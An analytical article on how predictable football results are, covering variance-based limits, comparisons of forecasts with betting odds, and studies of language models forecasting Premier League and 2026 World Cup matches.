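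Heuer found no match-to-match changes beyond the slower changes in form, but the data do not measure this very precisely. An error of 0.06 in the random variance is enough to hide match-to-match changes of about 0.17 goals per team, and an error of 0.12 could hide changes as large as the 0.24 goals that Heuer found for form.

The check seems to support the Poisson model to within about 10%. The limit does not depend on the model, because 2.71 comes directly from the results.

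### Half a season

Over the 17 matches of a half-season, luck has a variance of 17 × 2.71, or about 46, which gives a standard deviation of 6.8 goals. Form counts as luck here because nobody can know at Christmas who will be in good form in March.

Heuer and Rubner had earlier put the limit at √(17 × 2.95), or 7.1 goals. Their limit was higher because the 2.95 included the effect of opponents' strength, which has a variance of 0.21. Each team plays every other team exactly once in a half-season, so the opponents add no luck. Removing their effect reduces the random variance to 2.74 and again gives a limit of 6.8 goals.

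The table, based on data from 1995/96 to 2010/11, shows how their forecasts for the second half of a Bundesliga season approached the limit of 7.1. The last column gives the share of the avoidable error variance (10.5² − 7.1²) that each forecast removes.

| What the forecaster knows at halfway | Typical error in goals | Avoidable error removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the teams | 10.5 | 0% |
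| Goals in the first half of the season | 8.7 | 57% |
| Chances for goals in the first half | 8.0 | 77% |
| The same chances, plus last season's | 7.8 | 83% |
| All of these, plus squad market values | 7.7 | 86% |
| Every team's true strength | 7.1 | 100% |

Most of what a forecaster can learn about the teams comes from counting chances over 17 matches. Knowing everything else about them would improve the forecast by less than one goal per half-season. The possible improvement is slightly larger when measured against the lower limit of 6.8.

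Heuer repeated the calculation for the later seasons, using each statistic's correlation with strength. With no information, the typical error was 12.0 goals, up from 10.5 in the earlier seasons because the teams had become more unequal. Predicting from goals reduced the error to 8.85, from passes to 8.75, from chances to 8.05 and from the packing rate to 7.55. The limit was 6.8. (The paper's text gives 8.05 for goals, but that is the figure for chances, and the paper's own formula gives 8.85 for goals.) The packing and pass figures again come from only two seasons each.

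A half-season is much more predictable than a match. Perfect knowledge of the teams explains about 68% of the variance in a half-season's goal difference, reducing it from 12.0² to 6.8², compared with 20% for one match.

The random variance in points is 1.43 per match, so even when team strength is known, the typical forecast error cannot fall below 4.9 points for a half-season or 6.9 for a full season. Heuer and Rubner's halfway forecasts had a typical error of about 6 points, roughly the difference between winning and losing two matches. A team expected to earn 41 points over a full season can easily finish with 34 or 48, so luck can decide whether a club in the lower half of the table is relegated.

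The limit can also be used to test claims about forecasting methods. Heuer discusses a study by Cintia and colleagues that predicted points in the 2013/14 Bundesliga from passing data, with an error of 9.1, whose square is 1.7 times the square of the limit. Cintia and colleagues then adjusted for how efficiently each team had turned attempts into goals that season, and Heuer thinks the improved fit probably beat the limit. But a team's scoring efficiency is part of its results that season. A method that beats the limit over many seasons has almost certainly used information from the results it was meant to predict.

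### How often a perfect forecaster would pick the right result

Heuer's limit is in goals, but most people judge a forecaster by how often the predicted result happens. The variances make it possible to calculate this for a forecaster who knows both teams' strength and form, under four assumptions:

- The expected goal difference between the home team and the visitors follows a normal distribution across matches.
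- Its average is 0.3 goals, the home advantage in 2007/08.
- Its standard deviation is √(0.68 + 0.11), or 0.89 goals.
- Each match has 2.86 expected goals in total, and the two teams score independently according to the Poisson formula.

Each expected goal difference then gives a probability for a home win, a draw and an away win. The forecaster picks the most likely result, which is never the draw when 2.86 goals are expected. Averaging the highest probability over all matches gives an accuracy of 54.6%. Always picking the home team would be right in 45.0% of the same matches, so knowing the teams' strengths perfectly adds fewer than ten correct results per 100 matches.

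The average hides large differences between matches. In the table, the favourite is the team with more expected goals once home advantage is included.

| Favourite's lead in expected goals | Share of matches | Favourite wins |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 | 40% | 43% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 31% | 55% |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 18% | 66% |
| Over 1.5 | 11% | 79% |

In two matches out of five, then, even a perfect forecaster would be wrong more often than right.

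The ceiling changes slightly with the method. Replacing the Poisson formula with a normal distribution that has the measured random variance of 2.60, and counting everything between −0.5 and +0.5 goals as a draw, gives 55.6%. Both methods predict too few draws, 22% and 21% of matches, compared with about a quarter in the big leagues. Correcting this would turn some of the favourites' predicted wins into draws, so a ceiling of 55% is probably about one percentage point too high.

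The limit depends more on the spread of team strength than on the method. With the informative variance of 0.21 from the 1995/96 to 2010/11 seasons and no knowledge of form, the standard deviation of the expected goal difference is only 0.65, and the same two calculations give 50.7% and 51.6%. An accuracy of 53% would have been out of reach in the earlier Bundesliga but possible in the later one. Fischer and Heuer report that published models for the Soccer Prediction Challenge, a contest that supplied only past results from 52 leagues, correctly predicted 51.5% to 53.9% of matches. These figures are close to the calculated limit, although each league in the contest has its own limit.

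Log loss captures more of the benefit of knowing the teams. In the same Poisson calculation, it falls from about 1.06 for a forecaster who knows only the base rates to about 0.96 for one who knows strength and form. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) shows that the largest possible improvement in log loss over the base rates is exactly the mutual information between the outcome and the available information, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Here it is about 0.1, and no model can increase it without new information.

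### What could move the limit

Heuer's 20% is an average over a league. The luck in a match between the best and worst teams is about as large as in any other, but the expected goal difference can be large enough to outweigh it. In a match between equal teams on neutral ground, the winner is unpredictable.

Women's football in Spain is an extreme case. Barcelona won 29 of their 30 league matches in 2023/24 and drew the other (Flepp, Pawlowski and Richardson, 2025, *Suspense and Surprise in European Football*). Anyone who picked Barcelona every week was right 97% of the time, which is evidence of very uneven matches, not of forecasting skill.

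The same effect makes the limit differ between leagues and periods. Heuer's formula, applied to the variances given earlier for other competitions, gives the following shares, with form counted as luck.

| League and seasons | Informative variance | Random variance in one match | Predictable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundesliga, 1987/88–2007/08 | 0.215 | 2.8 | 13% |
| Premier League, 1996/97–2006/07 | 0.25 | 2.55 | 16% |
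| Bundesliga, 2005/06–2016/17 | 0.34 | 2.71 | 20% |

In the Champions League and Europa League, Csurilla and Csató's average of Elo and market-value forecasts removed 25% of the squared error in goal difference. That is more than a perfect forecast could remove in the Bundesliga, because clubs in European competitions differ more in strength. Comparing a forecast in one competition with a limit from another can make an ordinary method appear to come close to the limit or even exceed it.

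The limit also depends on what the forecaster knows. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that any claim about irreducible error holds only for a given set of information, and that researchers can never be sure they have reached the limit. The first point applies to Heuer's limit, which assumes that the forecaster knows each team's strength that season and its current form, but nothing specific to the match.

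Line-ups are the most obvious source of extra information. If the absence of a key player makes a team 0.3 goals weaker, its chance of winning an even match falls by about seven percentage points. Heuer calls it a matter of taste whether to count such match-day effects as predictable. Either way, they make little difference to his average, because changes that last only one match can account for little of the measured variance. A long injury is already reflected in form, and most line-ups are close to what everyone expects.

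Yan and Rahal's warning applies more strongly to limits that researchers infer from the failure of their best models, since a better model may come along. Heuer's estimate comes from how much the same teams' results vary from match to match, and does not depend on any forecasting model. A large hidden influence that could be known before kick-off would make goal differences spread more widely than the Poisson model implies, but they spread less widely. Teams easing off when ahead may mask such an influence, so this argument sets only a rough bound and cannot exclude a modest gain. If the whole 0.15 or so that this effect might hide were knowable, the predictable share would rise from 23% to about 28%.

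The limit applies only before kick-off, because each goal or red card is new information. Players still have some control over what happens. Heuer's example is a long shot by Cristiano Ronaldo, which may miss by a wide margin but is still more likely to go in than most other players' shots. That skill is part of his team's strength, while luck is the variation in outcome when the same team takes the same kind of shot many times.

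### Is football becoming more predictable?

Forecasts should improve as teams become more unequal, even if forecasters learn nothing new. The Bundesliga variances suggest that German teams did become more unequal, as the informative variance rose from about 0.21 in the seasons up to 2010/11 to 0.34 in those from 2005/06 to 2016/17. The two periods share six seasons, so the difference between the oldest and newest seasons must be larger. Much of the increase may come from Bayern Munich, since one exceptional team can add a lot to the variance across 18 teams.

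Maimone and Yasseri (2021) analysed 87,816 matches from 11 European top divisions between 1993 and 2019 in *Football is becoming more predictable*, the best-known study of the question. Within each season, they linked every loser to the team that beat it and rated teams highly if they had beaten other highly rated teams. They then tested how well the difference in teams' ratings separated home wins from away wins in later matches, leaving out draws. Their measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that the home team's rating advantage was larger in a randomly chosen home win than in a randomly chosen away win. Random guessing would score 0.5.

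The title is broader than the evidence. Average AUC rose significantly between the first ten and last ten seasons in England, Germany, Portugal and Spain, but not in the other seven countries. When Maimone and Yasseri used Elo ratings instead, the rise became significant in Greece and was no longer significant in Germany. Four significant results out of 11 are still many more than chance would usually produce. All leagues also seemed to move towards an AUC of about 0.75.

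Results were more predictable when teams' points were more unequal, with correlations from 0.41 in Belgium to 0.87 in Spain. These correlations probably overstate the link, because in a season when favourites happen to win more often than expected, both the points table and the ratings look more decisive, even if the teams are no more unequal than before.

In *Predictability, Home Advantage, and Fairness in Team Sports*, Coscia describes repeating the analysis on about 300,000 matches from 49 leagues in nine sports. Predictability rose in football and volleyball, and perhaps in baseball, while the other sports showed no clear trend or became less predictable. The full paper, *Which sport is becoming more predictable?* (2024), also found that leagues run on the North American model, which helps weak teams to recover, tend to be less predictable. This fits the idea that inequality drives predictability.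 The study is weaker as confirmation of the football result, because Coscia deliberately copied Maimone and Yasseri's method.

*When Do Sports Leagues Stop Being Competitive?* (Li, Xu and Hu, 2026) gives a more direct estimate for England. Its model estimates each team's ability from wins, draws and defeats in the 25 Premier League seasons from 1995/96 to 2019/20, and adds up the gaps in ability between all pairs of teams. It then groups seasons with the same total, which produced two groups. The league moved to the more unequal group in 2005/06 and did not return to the more even one until 2010/11.

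A sudden move in one year is partly a product of the method, so the direction of the change is better supported than its date. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their model turns gradual change into jumps between groups, and that the number of groups depends on settings they chose. They also ignore the margin of victory.

We also cannot judge from a league's inequality how exciting the title race will be or how well anyone can forecast the season in August. In 2011/12, Manchester City and Manchester United finished level on 89 points, with Arsenal 19 points behind in third. Li and colleagues place that season in the unequal group, along with 2015/16, when Leicester City were surprise champions. Their estimates reflect Leicester's strength because they use results from the whole season, which a forecaster does not have before the first match.

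Flepp and colleagues measured suspense in 25,389 matches from the five biggest men's leagues between 2010/11 and 2023/24. They used betting odds to estimate each team's scoring rate, then calculated, for each minute, how much a goal in the next minute would have changed the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win. A match's suspense is the total over 90 minutes. Matches with a strong favourite usually have less suspense.

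Suspense changed only slightly in most leagues, and the larger changes were in individual clubs' matches. It fell by about 3.9% per season in Manchester City's matches and 3.1% in Paris Saint-Germain's, and rose by 4.5% in Real Madrid's and 5.6% in Barcelona's. The other English teams' matches showed no trend. Suspense is only a loose guide to predictability because it also depends on when goals are scored. Its correlation with the gap between the two teams' pre-match chances of winning was −0.39.

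The Spanish figures seem to contradict Maimone and Yasseri, who found rising predictability in Spain. But the periods differ, and both can be right if the two biggest clubs pulled away from the rest until some time in the 2010s and the others then partly caught up. European competition shows a similar turning point. *Competitive balance in the UEFA Champions League group stage* (2024) found no overall decline in balance between 2003/04 and 2023/24, but balance measured by pre-match Elo ratings fell until 2014/15 and then improved. *What is the most competitive sport?* measured how often the team with the worse record won, and found that English top-flight football had become less competitive over 60 years.

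The decline in home advantage, which Maimone and Yasseri found in all 11 leagues, has lowered accuracy. The decline would not affect their AUC, because a bonus that is equal for every home team does not change which matches have the largest rating gaps. But removing home advantage from the calculation above, while leaving the teams' strengths unchanged, lowers a perfect forecaster's accuracy from 54.6% to 53.8%. Growing inequality in the Bundesliga raised that accuracy by about four percentage points, so the loss of home advantage would cancel only a small part of the gain.

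## How close real forecasts come to the limit

Nobody can measure the prediction limit precisely for a single league and season, so forecasters usually compare their predictions with betting odds. Odds are public, exist for almost every professional match, and are hard to beat.

### Betting odds as the benchmark

A bookmaker who sets the odds on a result too high loses money to bettors who notice, so the odds move as bets and news arrive. By kick-off they reflect transfers, injuries and usually the announced line-ups, which a model based on past results leaves out. Heuer and Rubner cite studies in which statistical models predicted better than experts and amateurs but worse than bookmakers. Pitcan uses Pinnacle's closing odds where available, because that bookmaker has low margins and accepts large bets.

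Odds contain the bookmaker's margin, so they overstate the probabilities. A winning bet at odds of 1.60 returns €1.60 for every euro bet, including the stake, so the bet breaks even if it wins 1/1.60, or 62.5%, of the time. If the odds are 1.60 for a home win, 4.00 for a draw and 5.50 for an away win, the three inverse odds add up to 1.057. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the extra 5.7% is the margin.

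The simplest way to remove the margin is to divide each of the inverse odds by 1.057. This assumes that the margin is proportionally the same on every result, but bettors tend to lose more per euro on outsiders than on favourites (the favourite-longshot bias), so simple division makes outsiders look too likely. Shin's method, which Pitcan uses, attributes the bias to bettors with inside information. It finds the share of such bettors that makes the probabilities add up to 1, typically 1.7% in Pitcan's data. The power method raises all the inverse odds to the same power, here 1.062.

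| Result | Odds | Inverse odds | Simple division | Shin's method | Power method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 1.60 | 62.5% | 59.1% | 60.2% | 60.7% |
| Draw | 4.00 | 25.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% | 22.9% |
| Away win | 5.50 | 18.2% | 17.2% | 16.5% | 16.4% |

Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026), in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, compared methods of turning odds into probabilities on 90,014 football matches, using five bookmakers' odds from 2012 to 2024. They propose lowering all the inverse odds by the same number of standard errors, which gave better probabilities for most of the bookmakers than older methods that use only the odds. Their one-parameter formula, fitted to past results to correct the favourite-longshot bias, beat the usual regression methods for all five.

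Goto and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the margin and the accuracy of the odds. This counts against Shin's explanation, because a market with few insiders should have a smaller margin and less accurate odds. The result also doesn't support the idea that low-margin odds are the most accurate, though Pinnacle's closing odds have the separate advantage of being set just before kick-off.

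The choice of method matters little when the margin is small. If the power method is right in the example above, simple division raises the expected log loss by only about 0.0005. With a margin of 17%, the increase would be about 0.005, enough to affect a comparison between a good model and a bookmaker.

### What each kind of information adds

Heuer and Rubner tested their regression on single Bundesliga matches from 2002/03 to 2006/07, adding one kind of information at a time. They compared it with Oddset, the sports bet run by Germany's state lotteries. The table gives the log loss.

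| Forecast | First 10 match days | All 34 match days |
|---|---|---|
| Home advantage only | 1.073 | 1.057 |
| Plus this season's matches | 1.054 | 1.013 |
| Plus last season's matches | 1.027 | 1.004 |
| Plus market value | 1.019 | 1.000 |
| Oddset | 1.025 | 1.012 |
| Lead over Oddset | 0.006 ± 0.009 | 0.012 ± 0.004 |

Log loss is easier to understand as the probability that a forecast typically gave to the actual result. This probability, a geometric average, was 34.7% for home advantage alone, 36.8% for the full model and 36.3% for Oddset.

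Over the whole season, the current season's matches accounted for 0.044 of the total improvement of 0.057. In the first ten match days, they accounted for only 0.019 of 0.054, while last season's matches accounted for 0.027, even though Heuer and Rubner added them second.

The improvement of 0.057 was about as large as it could be. Given the informative variance of 0.21 from 1995/96 to 2010/11, a forecast based on every team's exact strength would beat the home-advantage forecast by about 0.055, or by about 0.06 if it also took exact account of each team's current form. The real model had to estimate strength, and errors in its estimates should have reduced its improvement by about 0.01. But luck shifts an improvement measured over 1,530 matches by about 0.009, so it probably raised the model's result slightly in these five seasons. Teams may also have been less evenly matched in those years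 than on average.

For the whole season, the lead over Oddset is three times the error in that lead, but for the first ten match days, which contain only 450 matches, it is within the error. The full-season lead does not show that anyone can beat today's closing odds, because the Oddset odds came from a single bookmaker about twenty years ago. Heuer and Rubner report neither Oddset's margin nor when it set its odds, and odds published days before a match would miss late news. They removed the margin by simple division, which may account for part of the 0.012 lead if the margin was large.

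The regression's weights came partly from later seasons, as in the 2007/08 forecasts. Because the model has so few coefficients, this probably helped it only a little.

### A model against closing odds in Serie A

Pitcan's study from August 2026 is a harder test, covering 2,660 Serie A matches from 2019/20 to 2025/26. Pitcan chose the decay rate and other settings on earlier seasons, then refitted the Dixon and Coles model every two weeks using only past matches. The odds were Pinnacle's closing odds where available, with the margin removed by Shin's method.

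| Forecast | RPS | Log loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting odds | 0.1905 | 0.962 | 54.8% |
| Dixon and Coles model | 0.1972 | 0.986 | 53.4% |
| Same model with shots on target | 0.2001 | 0.996 | 52.9% |
| Base rate | 0.2318 | 1.085 | 40.6% |

The odds beat the Dixon and Coles model by 0.0067 in RPS (95% interval 0.0046 to 0.0088). They were better in all seven seasons, by between 0.0044 and 0.0101. Still, the model, which uses only dates, teams and scores, achieved 84% of the odds' improvement in RPS over the base rate.

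The Serie A odds were also about as accurate as the 55% calculated for a perfect forecaster in the Bundesliga, but that does not mean they were perfect. Their log loss was 0.12 better than that of the base rate. In the Bundesliga, knowing every team's strength and form would improve log loss by about 0.06 with the informative variance of 1995/96 to 2010/11, and by about 0.10 with the larger variance of 2005/06 to 2016/17. Serie A teams must therefore have differed more in strength than Bundesliga teams, or the odds must have contained useful news about individual matches, and probably both are true.

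A model can have a worse score than the odds and still contain something they lack. To test this, Pitcan mixed the two forecasts. For each result, the mixed probability is proportional to

(probability from the odds)^(1−w) × (probability from the model)^w

where w is the weight on the model, between 0 and 1. If the odds give 60%, 25% and 15% and the model gives 50%, 27% and 23%, a weight of one half gives 55.1%, 26.2% and 18.7%. Pitcan looked for the weight with the lowest log loss on the six seasons before the test period.

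Log loss was lowest when the model's weight, w, was zero, and it rose steadily as w increased. This was true in both the earlier seasons and the test seasons, so even someone who chose the weight after seeing the test results would have left the model out.

One possible explanation is that goals are too noisy, so Pitcan repeated the test with shots on target, converted to goals at league-wide rates of 31% to 32%. In a mixture of the two models, the shots model got a weight of 0.35 and the goals model 0.65, so each contained information that the other lacked. When Pitcan mixed both with the odds, their weights fell to zero. Bettors and bookmakers seem to have used both kinds of information already.

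The zero weight slightly undervalues the model. The home-win probabilities from the odds were not quite extreme enough. In a regression of results on the forecasts, the slope was 1.103 for the odds and 0.995 for the model, where 1 is ideal. The model's forecasts were less extreme than the odds, so mixing the two made the probabilities less extreme still. The model could therefore add a little information and still make the mixture worse than the odds alone. A negative w makes the odds more extreme instead, and when negative values were allowed, the best weight was −0.225. This improved the log loss in the test seasons by only 0.0006, which is within the error. Giving the odds and the model separate exponents that need not add up to 1 would distinguish extra information from this effect.

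Late team news explains some of the gap, as Pitcan acknowledges. The model has no information about injuries or suspensions, and forecasts that use a club's private data might still be more accurate than the odds.

Pitcan also checked how easily a coding mistake could change the result. A one-line code change that moved the cut-off date gave the model access to results it should not have had. This improved its RPS by 0.0123 and made it look better than the odds. A model that beats closing odds by a wide margin often contains a mistake of this kind.

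Another mistake is to give a model the odds as an input and then credit it for coming close to them. Pitcan did this in the earlier study with 53.0% accuracy. Nine more seasons of data and a better method raised that to 53.4%, a gain well within the error.

The Soccer Prediction Challenges of 2017 and 2023 reduce both problems because entrants had to submit forecasts before the matches took place. Published models from the contest were 51.5% to 53.9% accurate, similar to the accuracy of Pitcan's two models.

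### Language models betting on a past season

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, April 2026) tested five large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by having them bet through a simulation of the 2023/24 Premier League season. Each model received decades of results, player statistics and past odds, and could write and run its own code, but had no internet access. On each of about 120 match days, it received the odds, had to place at least one bet, and then received the results.

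The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing stakes so that a bettor's money grows as fast as possible in the long run. If a bet wins with probability p and pays r euros of profit per euro staked, the rule is to stake the fraction

f = (r × p − (1 − p)) / r

of one's money, and nothing if f is negative. With odds of 4.00, r is 3. A bettor who believes that the chance of winning is 28% should stake (0.84 − 0.72) / 3, or 4%.

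Log loss determines how fast the money grows. Suppose a bettor spreads all of it over the three results in proportion to the estimated probabilities. The average growth per match, measured as a natural logarithm, is then

log loss of the odds − log loss of the bettor − ln(1 + margin)

The margin in KellyBench was about 5.3%, so the last term is 0.052. Even with a lead of 0.012, the size of Heuer and Rubner's over Oddset, the bettor would lose about 4% per match. Choosing only the most promising bets reduces the loss, but forecasting slightly better than the odds is usually not enough to make a profit.

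The language models did not forecast better. Grady and colleagues ran each model five times. The table shows each model's return on its starting money and the gap between its log loss and that of the odds on the bets it placed.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Log loss minus that of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0.016 |
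| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 0.080 |

Every model lost money on average. Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything. The log-loss gaps probably exaggerate how poor the forecasts were overall, because models bet mainly when they disagree with the odds, which is when they are most likely to be wrong.

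The returns depend on caution as well as forecasting skill. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded it had no advantage and reduced its stakes to pennies, which protected its money without improving its forecasts. Kimi K2.5, by contrast, wrote a correct Kelly formula but never used it, and in one run it accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton.

Promoted teams were a common problem, as they are for the regression. Luton had last played in the top division in 1992, so the data contained no Premier League matches for them. In 22 of the 25 runs, the model had no general method for promoted teams. Runs in which the model kept updating its forecasts lost 11.1% on average, compared with 70.0% for those that never did. The stronger language models also updated more often, so updating may not have caused the difference.

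The season was already over, so the models might have remembered the results. In one run, GPT-5.4's reasoning mentioned that Manchester City had won 3–0 at Burnley, but the run still followed its statistical model. Grady and colleagues had told the models to bet only by fixed rules and found no sign that they cheated. Remembering results would have raised the returns, so it is a poor explanation for the losses. However, all 25 runs used the same season, and newer models may do better.

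### The 2026 World Cup

Language models cannot have memorized the results of matches that have not yet been played. During the World Cup in June and July 2026, four research groups asked language models to predict all 104 matches in advance and compared the predictions with betting odds.

*WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 systems and also used prices from Polymarket, a website where people trade on the outcomes of events, and the most common prediction in a group of football fans. *WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a separate project, tested six models. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) tested seven, and *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested four. The Brier scores in the table add up the errors for all three possible results (win, draw and loss).

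| Study | Measure | Best model | Best model's score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Gui and colleagues | Accuracy | Claude Opus 4.7 with search | 70.7% | 68.3% (BetVictor), 65.4% (Polymarket) |
| Wang, Bian and colleagues | Accuracy | Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.3% | 64.4% |
| Schröder and colleagues | Brier score | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.497 | 0.498 |
| Ding and colleagues | Brier score | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | 0.4688 |

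The best model looks slightly better than the odds in three of the four studies, but choosing the best of several models after the tournament biases the comparison in the models' favour. The 13 systems in WorldCupArena averaged 65.6% accuracy, about the same as Polymarket and below both BetVictor and the fans, who reached 69.7%. The six models that Wang, Bian and colleagues tested averaged 63.9%, against 64.4% for always backing the bookmaker's favourite.

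The system's 70.7% in WorldCupArena must also come from fewer matches than the 68.3% for the bookmaker BetVictor, which fits 71 correct predictions out of 104. No whole number of correct predictions out of 104 gives 70.7%. Wang, Gui and colleagues warn that the sets of matches and the times of the forecasts differ.

Language models' forecasts come close to the odds partly because the models read the odds. In Ding and colleagues' study, each model's probability of a win for the first-named team had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the probability from the odds, and all four models picked the same result in 92% of matches. Claude cited the betting market in every forecast. The six models in Wang, Bian and colleagues' study picked the bookmaker's favourite in 86% to 90% of matches. As with Pitcan's earlier study, matching the odds after seeing them shows little independent skill.

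Web search helped models that otherwise had only basic details of each match. Schröder and colleagues had every model make forecasts with and without search, and searching improved the average Brier score by 0.023 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.040). With search, the models mentioned odds in their explanations 60 percentage points more often. In WorldCupArena, searching brought no reliable gain, probably because the models without search were already given news, statistics and any available odds.

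Ding and colleagues' figures show a tie between the market and the best models, although they conclude that no model beat the market. The market had the best Brier score over the whole tournament, by 0.0017, but Gemini had a better score in the group stage and three models had better scores in the knockout rounds. Grok and Claude also had a slightly lower log loss than the market overall, at 0.803 and 0.806 against 0.807.

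The four models also placed virtual bets, with returns per dollar staked ranging from −18.1% for Claude to +10.3% for Grok. Betting the same amount on the favourite in every match would have returned about 10%, because favourites won more often than their odds implied. The random error in that return is about 8 percentage points, so the tournament is weak evidence of which model bets well.

Wang, Bian and colleagues criticise their models for predicting only 8 to 14 draws when 27 matches were level after 90 minutes. Even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would predict very few draws, so this is not a fault if the aim is accuracy. It matters more whether the models gave draws a high enough probability, which cannot be tested by looking only at the most likely result.

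Shianifar and Faiud (2026), in *AI World Cup 2026*, asked ten AI assistants to forecast the whole World Cup before it began. The assistants got between 58% and 64% of the group-stage results right. Their final ranking depended almost entirely on their points from the knockout rounds, which had a correlation of 0.986 with their total points. GPT-5.5 Thinking came first and was the only assistant to pick Spain, the eventual champions.

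Two assistants scored no knockout points, although each correct team in the round of 32 was worth two points and both had forecast the groups reasonably well. Their brackets were more likely missing or unreadable than wrong about all 32 teams.

### What 104 matches can show

An accuracy of 65% over 104 matches has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points. Schröder and colleagues report that Gemini's day-ahead forecasts were 63.7% accurate, with a 95% interval from 54.0% to 72.6%. That range would include the accuracy of both an ordinary model and a forecaster better than any bookmaker. They compared models in 21 pairs and found no statistically significant differences.

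Comparing two forecasters on the same matches is more precise, because luck affects both in mostly the same way, but it still doesn't show which is better here. In Wang, Bian and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 was right in two more matches than the bookmaker's favourite. Each of the six models disagreed with the favourite in only 10 to 15 matches, and a couple of late goals could have reversed the order.

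Pitcan's results indicate roughly how many matches a reliable comparison needs. The gap of 0.0067 in RPS between the odds and the Dixon and Coles model had a standard error of about 0.0011 over 2,660 matches. Over the 104 matches of a World Cup, the standard error would be 0.0054, nearly as large as the gap. To detect such a gap four times out of five, a study would need about 530 matches, or five World Cups. Language models' forecasts are closer to the odds than the Dixon and Coles model's are, which reduces the standard error but probably also the gap.

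The choice of odds can matter more than the choice of model. Closing odds had a Brier score of 0.498 in Schröder and colleagues' study. The odds in Ding and colleagues' study, which for the knockout rounds were mostly one bookmaker's opening odds, scored 0.469 on the same tournament. This difference of 0.029 is far larger than the gap between the best model and the odds in either study. The odds came from different sources, and the studies may also have treated matches that went to extra time differently.

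A tournament is even less useful for comparing accuracy between stages. Wang, Bian and colleagues report that the models' accuracy fell from 86.5% in the round of 32 to 8.3% in the semi-finals, where the models had the most information. But there were only two semi-finals, and the bookmaker's favourite won neither.

World Cup accuracy cannot be compared with league accuracy because World Cup teams differ much more in strength. Before Spain played Cape Verde, the market gave Spain an 89.1% chance of winning, which is rare in a league. All 13 systems in WorldCupArena picked Spain, but the match ended 0–0. On average, those systems predicted 55.4% of results correctly when the odds gave no result a probability above 50%, and 75.5% when one result had a probability of at least 65%. Matches with such a strong favourite are more common in a World Cup than in most leagues.

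Judging by closing odds, the World Cup was easier to predict than Serie A. The odds had a Brier score of 0.498 at the World Cup and 0.572 over seven seasons of Serie A, and the favourite won 64.4% of World Cup matches and 54.8% of Serie A matches. A language model with 64% accuracy at the World Cup may therefore be no better at forecasting than a Serie A model with 54%.
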